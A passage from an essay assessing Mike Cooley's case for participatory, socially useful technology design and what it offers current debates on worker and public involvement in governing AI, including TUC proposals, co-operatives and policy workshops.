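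Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that Swedish graphic workers had kept their occupation to a much greater extent than those in English-speaking countries. That may owe more to the general strength of Swedish unions than to UTOPIA, a project of fifteen people who used a cardboard mock-up of a printer. UTOPIA's lasting product was its method. Bødker and colleagues say that most developers now at least claim to support involving users early, and they admit that they themselves became more designers than politicians.

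### Who has the right to decide

Even if all of Cooley's factual claims are true, a manager could agree that the machinist's knowledge is an excellent reason to ask her opinion, and then decide alone. Cooley can answer that asking is not enough, because the machinist cannot put her tacit knowledge in a questionnaire and so has to be there and try the machine. But this only justifies including her in the process, not giving her a vote.

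Enid Mumford helped office staff in British firms design their own computer systems. In Rader and Wingert's summary, she gave two separate reasons for participation: people have a moral right to control their own destinies, at work as much as elsewhere, and staff know their own jobs. She also distinguished three degrees of participation. Specialists may consult the staff but make the main decisions themselves, representatives of the staff may decide jointly with specialists and managers, or the whole department may decide. The staff's knowledge is enough to justify consulting them, but giving them a share in the decision has to rest on the moral right or something like it.

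Cooley could adopt Mumford's premise, and one of his own examples suggests that he should. At the Enterprise Board he was working on medical software that would show a general practitioner the assumptions behind its advice and offer doctor and patient several treatments, so that they would have to discuss the choice. The patient has a say because it is her body, whether or not she knows any medicine. A machinist can make a similar claim about a machine she will work at all day. Her claim is weaker for products, because buyers and neighbours have to live with those too.

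In a passage of *Architect or Bee?* that Hill quotes in a review of the 2015 edition, Cooley also argues that workers constrained by Taylorism will not develop the self-confidence to play "a vigorous and creative part in society as a whole". If so, control at work would matter as practice for citizenship. Hill objects that the Lucas workers had shown this self-confidence under capitalism. They are a weak counterexample, though, because their work had kept more of its skill than most factory jobs.

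### Whose needs, and whose skills

Even people with an undisputed right to decide will disagree about what is useful. The movement mostly left the question to practical discussion of particular designs. In a passage from *Architect or Bee?* that Smith quotes, Cooley warned people not to let "technocratic, scientific jargon" silence their sense of what was necessary. This approach may work when people are choosing between two wheelchairs on a workshop floor. It helps much less when a budget can cover wheelchairs or home insulation but not both, and the people who need each are not part of the same discussion.

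The best reply is that no definition of usefulness could settle such conflicts, so people need a fair way to handle them. Some groups have found one. A committee of residents who used PARTIAL to design a community centre argued over whether to limit their own spending, and compromised. When severe financial limits came anyway, they split the building into four yearly stages, each complete in itself, as Rader and Wingert report. Mumford's method went further by giving weights to each interest group's goals and having members of the design team speak for absent groups, such as customers and taxpayers. She accepted that some conflicts would still need a political solution. Design meetings therefore cannot replace an elected body or some other accountable authority, and Cooley's case is stronger if he does not claim that they can.

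Smith reports that the feminists who complained that male engineers overlooked unpaid work at home, among them Huws and Liff, also wanted the movement to look at consumption and at jobs outside manufacturing. Their criticism applies to Cooley's argument as well as to the movement's membership. His model worker is the toolroom turner, and protecting one established skill can harm people who have a different one. Van den Besselaar observes that UTOPIA's tools affected typists as well as journalists.

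In Cooley's defence, his premises apply beyond metalwork. Nurses and clerks have tacit knowledge too, and Mumford had already shown that office staff could design their own systems. Van den Besselaar and a colleague reviewed some fifteen participatory projects and found that their focus had shifted over two decades from manufacturing towards clerical and service jobs done largely by women. They judged the projects relatively successful, although participation generally ended when the researchers left. This answers the critics on paid work but not on housework, where there is no employer to bargain with and no union to represent the workers.

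### How much room there is to steer

Van den Besselaar's own objection is the most damaging, because it concerns what happens after a good design exists. He examined 27 workers' plans from large companies' plants in the Netherlands in the early 1980s, all but one of them reactions to closure or drastic reorganisation. Ten contained ideas for new products, and three led to technological innovation. Companies took up parts of two of these, one for burning polluted soil and one for packing. Workers at a third plant found a new way to make motor fuel from maize, but petrol was cheaper.

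He explains such results partly by lock-in. As more people adopt a technology, it gets cheaper and better, and suppliers and habits form around it, until even a superior rival can no longer displace it. His example is the victory of the VHS video cassette over Betamax. Cooley might welcome this as proof that one must act early, but in the early years, as van den Besselaar also points out, a technology's social effects are often hard to predict. By the time people know them, the technology has become part of vested interests. Prototypes help only a little. A graphic worker trying out a wooden mouse can learn how the new tool will change her working day, but not how it will affect employment in printing.

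Cooley's defenders can point to van den Besselaar's own finding that participation worked fairly well in small projects, and to his view that new technologies may mature in niches sheltered from the dominant technology. They can also cite the Swedish white-collar union confederation TCO, which influenced a mass market by certifying computer equipment. Bødker and colleagues report that by 2000 more than 100 million people had computers or screens with its label. Most of them did not know that a trade union had certified their screens. TCO made the label a selling point, with support from user organisations, so market competition worked in its favour.

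## What the essay bears on in the democratic governance of AI

People who want more democratic control of digital technology still cite the Lucas workers, and some now do so in arguments about AI. They usually cite the Lucas Plan or one of Cooley's other works, so any influence of the 1986 essay is indirect. Several AI projects also resemble what Cooley proposed, but the people running them do not mention him and may only have run into the same problem.

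### What later writers took from Lucas

Holtwell (2018), in *Bringing Back The Lucas Plan*, adapts the plan for the technology industry. He complains that companies such as Facebook design their products to hold people's attention for advertisers, and wants the companies' workers to control design instead. Workers might win seats on company boards, as they have in much of continental Europe, and help decide what the company makes. They might also refuse to build things. Holtwell imagines a Facebook programmer who refuses to make a button red because research shows that it would do nothing for users' well-being, with the support of colleagues throughout the company. He ends with a 1980 passage in which Cooley says that people must decide whether to act as architects or behave like bees.

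Holtwell saw that his proposal might solve little if it moved control from management to a "tech worker aristocracy". Technology companies employ well-paid programmers, but they also depend on content moderators, warehouse staff and drivers who earn far less. He mentions AI only in passing, when he remarks that Facebook trains its AI on the moderators' work. His red-button example also leaves out the users, since the programmer reads research about them and decides for them.

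The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology commissioned a longer study, *Shaping digital futures in work and society*, from the British think tank Autonomy. For it, Jessica Thorne used archives and fourteen interviews, some with people who had worked on the Lucas Plan. Thorne takes from the plan the lesson that technology is political and that workers can win arguments about its direction. Thorne attributes these workers' ability to act ahead of the market to their access to "versatile technology". They were skilled enough to apply the engineering methods behind a military product to something else.

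Thorne's modern examples include platform co-operatives, which run an app or website much as Uber or eBay does but give their workers or users a share in control. Gig drivers in Driver's Seat, an American co-operative, collect data on their own journeys and sell it through the co-operative to public agencies that want to reduce congestion. Members can elect a majority of the board. Driver's Seat is closer to Cooley's idea of democracy than Holtwell's programmer is, because the people who generate the data also help govern its use.

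Campaigners close to the original plan have linked it to AI more explicitly. The New Lucas Plan group helped to organise a 50th-anniversary conference in Manchester on 21 November 2026. INDEP's advance publicity, *Lucas Plan 50th Anniversary Celebration* (2026), included the slogan "Human-centred technology, not AI-driven automation and deskilling", which is close to Cooley's vocabulary. In *This could be our moment!* (2026), Dave King, one of the main organisers, compared Lucas management's efforts to impose automation and Taylorist discipline with AI's "automation of everything". He also named AI, fascism and climate collapse as threats to human survival. There is no reason to attribute that view to the rest of the group or to Cooley.

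David Elliott, the stewards' former adviser, wrote about the conference in *The Lucas Plan 50 years on* (Renew Extra Weekly, 2026). He mentions a workshop on AI but does not report what anyone said there, and he writes much more about community farming and the future of North Sea oil. He ends with a favourable assessment of the Lucas Plan generated by ChatGPT, and comments that maybe AI "isn't always reactionary". His account includes no proposal for an AI system like the stewards' proposals for heat pumps and buses.

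Dan McQuillan makes the most radical use of Lucas, calling for workers' and people's councils to restrain AI. In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, he cites as inspirations the Lucas workers and workers in Florence who occupied their axle factory and raised money to make cargo bikes and solar panels there. The councils would start from people's tacit understanding of how work really gets done, as Cooley does. Goldsmiths' *Resisting AI*, a university summary of McQuillan's book, includes "socially useful production" in the only acceptable future for advanced computation.

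But McQuillan recommends "decomputing", which includes refusing to depend on large-scale computer infrastructure, while Cooley spent years trying to get better computer systems built. McQuillan keeps the politics of the Lucas Plan but is much less interested in its engineering. McQuillan's dismissal of AI's output as "fake text and fake knowledge" is out of date, though the case for the councils does not depend on it.

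### Workers and the public in current AI projects

Cooley addressed his essay's conclusion to the unions, so the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of 47 British unions, is an obvious place to look for his influence. Thorne thinks the TUC probably would not have passed a 2017 resolution on converting arms production without the Lucas example, though in 2022 it narrowly passed a motion calling for more defence spending. The link to the TUC's AI policy is much weaker. Its *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025) calls for "socially useful innovation", which may echo the Lucas workers or may just be a convenient phrase.

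The proposals are close to Cooley's. The TUC wants public bodies to involve workers at every stage of acquiring a digital system, from defining the problem to writing the tender, designing the application and deploying it. Its example of what can happen otherwise is the Legal Aid Agency, which pays lawyers for publicly funded cases. In 2016, without consulting its case workers, the agency brought in a system that automated the assessment of barristers' claims. The system had an error rate of 19 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the case workers, and the agency had to sort out costly overpayments. A union representative played a central part in identifying the fault. This does not prove that consultation would have prevented the errors, but the case workers were so accurate that they were surely the right people to test a prototype.

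In some American projects workers have gone beyond consultation. The TUC reports that hospitality workers and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have together created tools for algorithmic management, in which software does some of a manager's job. Manufacturing unions have worked with the university on human-centred robots. Like UTOPIA's graphic workers, these workers take part early enough to change the design, but they may have the same trouble finding a company to produce and sell the result. The TUC also warns that the second Trump administration threatens the programmes that embed unions in publicly funded research.

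Jared Katzman of the University of Michigan involved people even earlier, in some cases before the technology existed. *Governing AI Proactively* (Katzman, 2025) describes workshops with Detroit's food sovereignty community, people who want local control over how their food is grown and distributed. The participants discussed scenarios such as an imaginary digital platform for pooling growers' produce, a dashboard for the city to track food data, and a real trial of composting robots. They foresaw that some of these systems could reduce farmers' autonomy or suppress cultural farming practices. They also kept asking who would make the decisions, and for whom.

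The Detroit participants wanted community co-operatives to govern such technology, because legal regulation alone had often failed the city's Black residents. They could propose any arrangement, but the workshops gave them no authority over the companies that might build the systems. Katzman draws on academic work on "anticipatory governance", which combines foresight about new technologies with practical ways of governing them. Katzman cites neither Cooley nor the Lucas workers, so the term's resemblance to Cooley's title is probably a coincidence.

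Participants in Katzman's next project have more power. It concerns Mondragón, a Spanish network of 92 co-operatives with more than 70,000 workers, where some firms want more advanced AI and others fear for their workers' welfare and their co-operative culture. In 2025 Katzman and a colleague at Mondragón University planned to interview people at one to three co-operatives and then work with them to design resources for governing AI. Many of Mondragón's workers are also its owners, so in principle they could reject a system or insist on changes, which the Lucas workers could not do. The project was to cover how the co-operatives adopt AI, but not how the models are built.

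The Partnership on AI is a non-profit organisation that brings AI companies together with other groups. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a policy workshop it held with the Windfall Trust in Washington, D.C. on 29 and 30 July 2026. The 46 participants came from leading AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. They considered one future in which AI disrupts work gradually by 2030 and another in which jobs disappear faster than new ones appear, then revised a list of policies and voted on it. The method resembles that of Toffler's assemblies, though he meant those for ordinary people and these participants were leaders of organisations.

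One group of participants discussed the United States and another the rest of the world. The second group gave relatively strong support to including workers in decisions about how AI is developed and deployed. Its strongest opposition was to a proposal to pause AI agents already in use to review their effects. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.) Opponents argued that design choices and regulation should deal with the risks before deployment.

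This objection resembles Cooley's argument about timing, but a company with agents already on the market has its own reasons for making it. Because of the workshop's confidentiality rule, we can't know whether company staff, union officials or both raised it. Workers can also have both early involvement and the power to stop a system, and those who can halt one have a better chance of being listened to when the next version is designed. Smith (2026), in *Looking forwards to the Lucas Plan*, stresses that the Lucas workers never expected managers or governments to give way without concerted pressure. Participants in the Washington workshop could recommend policies, but they were not redesigning an agent.

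The US government's approach to the most advanced models is almost the reverse of these projects. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. A month may be enough to inspect a finished model, but by then the developer has decided what to build. The framework includes officials but not the people who will work with the model. The government does, however, have power that no union or farmers' workshop has. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

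An elected government has a claim to act for the public, so the framework is not undemocratic merely because workers are absent from it. It also addresses a different problem from Cooley's, since a model could pass every safety inspection and still reduce a case worker's job to apologising for its decisions. Cooley wrote about skill, work and social need. His essay takes no position on AI catastrophe or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

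### Where the comparison with a lathe breaks down

Cooley's machinist knows what a lathe is for, but a general-purpose model, such as those behind chatbots, has no single workplace or group of users. A nurse, a bank clerk and a novelist may all use the same model, and each has tacit knowledge of only a small part of what it does.

Lucas components had definite uses, though the people making them did not always know what they were. Jim Brown, who joined the Bradford site as a training officer in 1977, told Thorne about workers who wound tiny electric motors by hand. He showed the staff a promotional film from the American company Lockheed, and they were disgusted to learn that the parts went into cruise missiles. No film could show the staff of an AI company every use of a general-purpose model, because nobody can list them all in advance.

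McQuillan thinks this generality is a large part of AI's commercial appeal, because a company can sell one product in every market. The TUC suggests putting more effort into "narrow" systems that reliably solve one identifiable problem. Users of a narrow system can say whether it solves the problem, which makes Cooley's method much easier to apply.

Cooley's method can also work when an employer builds a tool for a particular job on top of a general model. Suppose the Legal Aid Agency wanted to use a language model for barristers' claims. It could have the model decide each claim and leave case workers to handle complaints. Or it could have the model find the relevant rule and flag missing documents, while a case worker made the decision. These options are much like his two ways of programming a lathe. Case workers could try both versions on old claims before the agency committed to one.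 They would still have no say over the model's training data or what the developer changed in the next version.

Computing power is a harder obstacle. McQuillan says making a large model takes around 10^26 calculations. The Lucas workers borrowed what they needed to build their bus, but nobody can borrow that much computing power unnoticed. Even platform co-operatives, which need far less, often rely on large companies' software. Ludovica Rogers of Co-operatives UK told Thorne that the hope of co-operatives owning all their technology was "a bit of a Utopia", and she advises them to test the business on existing platforms first. A federation of courier co-operatives that began in France did write its own delivery software, which other co-operatives can use for a share of their revenue, but that is a much smaller undertaking than building an advanced AI model.

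Public money could narrow this gap, as the Greater London Council's money did for people who could not afford machine tools. Britain has a budget of £1 billion for public AI computing capacity, and the TUC wants some of that capacity to go to projects that support good work. The global group at the Washington workshop favoured wider access to open-source models trained on local data. With such a model, a union or a patients' group could build and demonstrate an alternative tool without training a model from scratch. An employer could still refuse to adopt the tool, and the Lucas Plan failed because the company refused its proposals.

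The pace of AI development also makes it hard to repeat what the stewards did. They took about a year over their plan, and in that time an AI company may replace the model a similar plan addresses. Katzman's answer is to build a lasting capacity to foresee a range of outcomes, prevent some harms and respond to the rest, rather than try to predict every harm. In a workplace, a standing committee with a right to examine each new system would suit this approach better than a single large plan.

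Cooley's argument about timing is weaker for software in one respect. An employer can often change how an AI tool behaves after installing it, whereas a factory could hardly rebuild its lathes, so criticism that comes after installation can sometimes still lead to changes. But a contract can prevent such changes. The TUC reports that some public bodies cannot switch suppliers, and that schools negotiate one by one over complex contracts for unproven products. It proposes that public bodies buy together to gain bargaining power. A few hundred schools buying together might persuade a large supplier to let teachers test and alter a product before the schools sign the contract, though a single school is unlikely to manage this.
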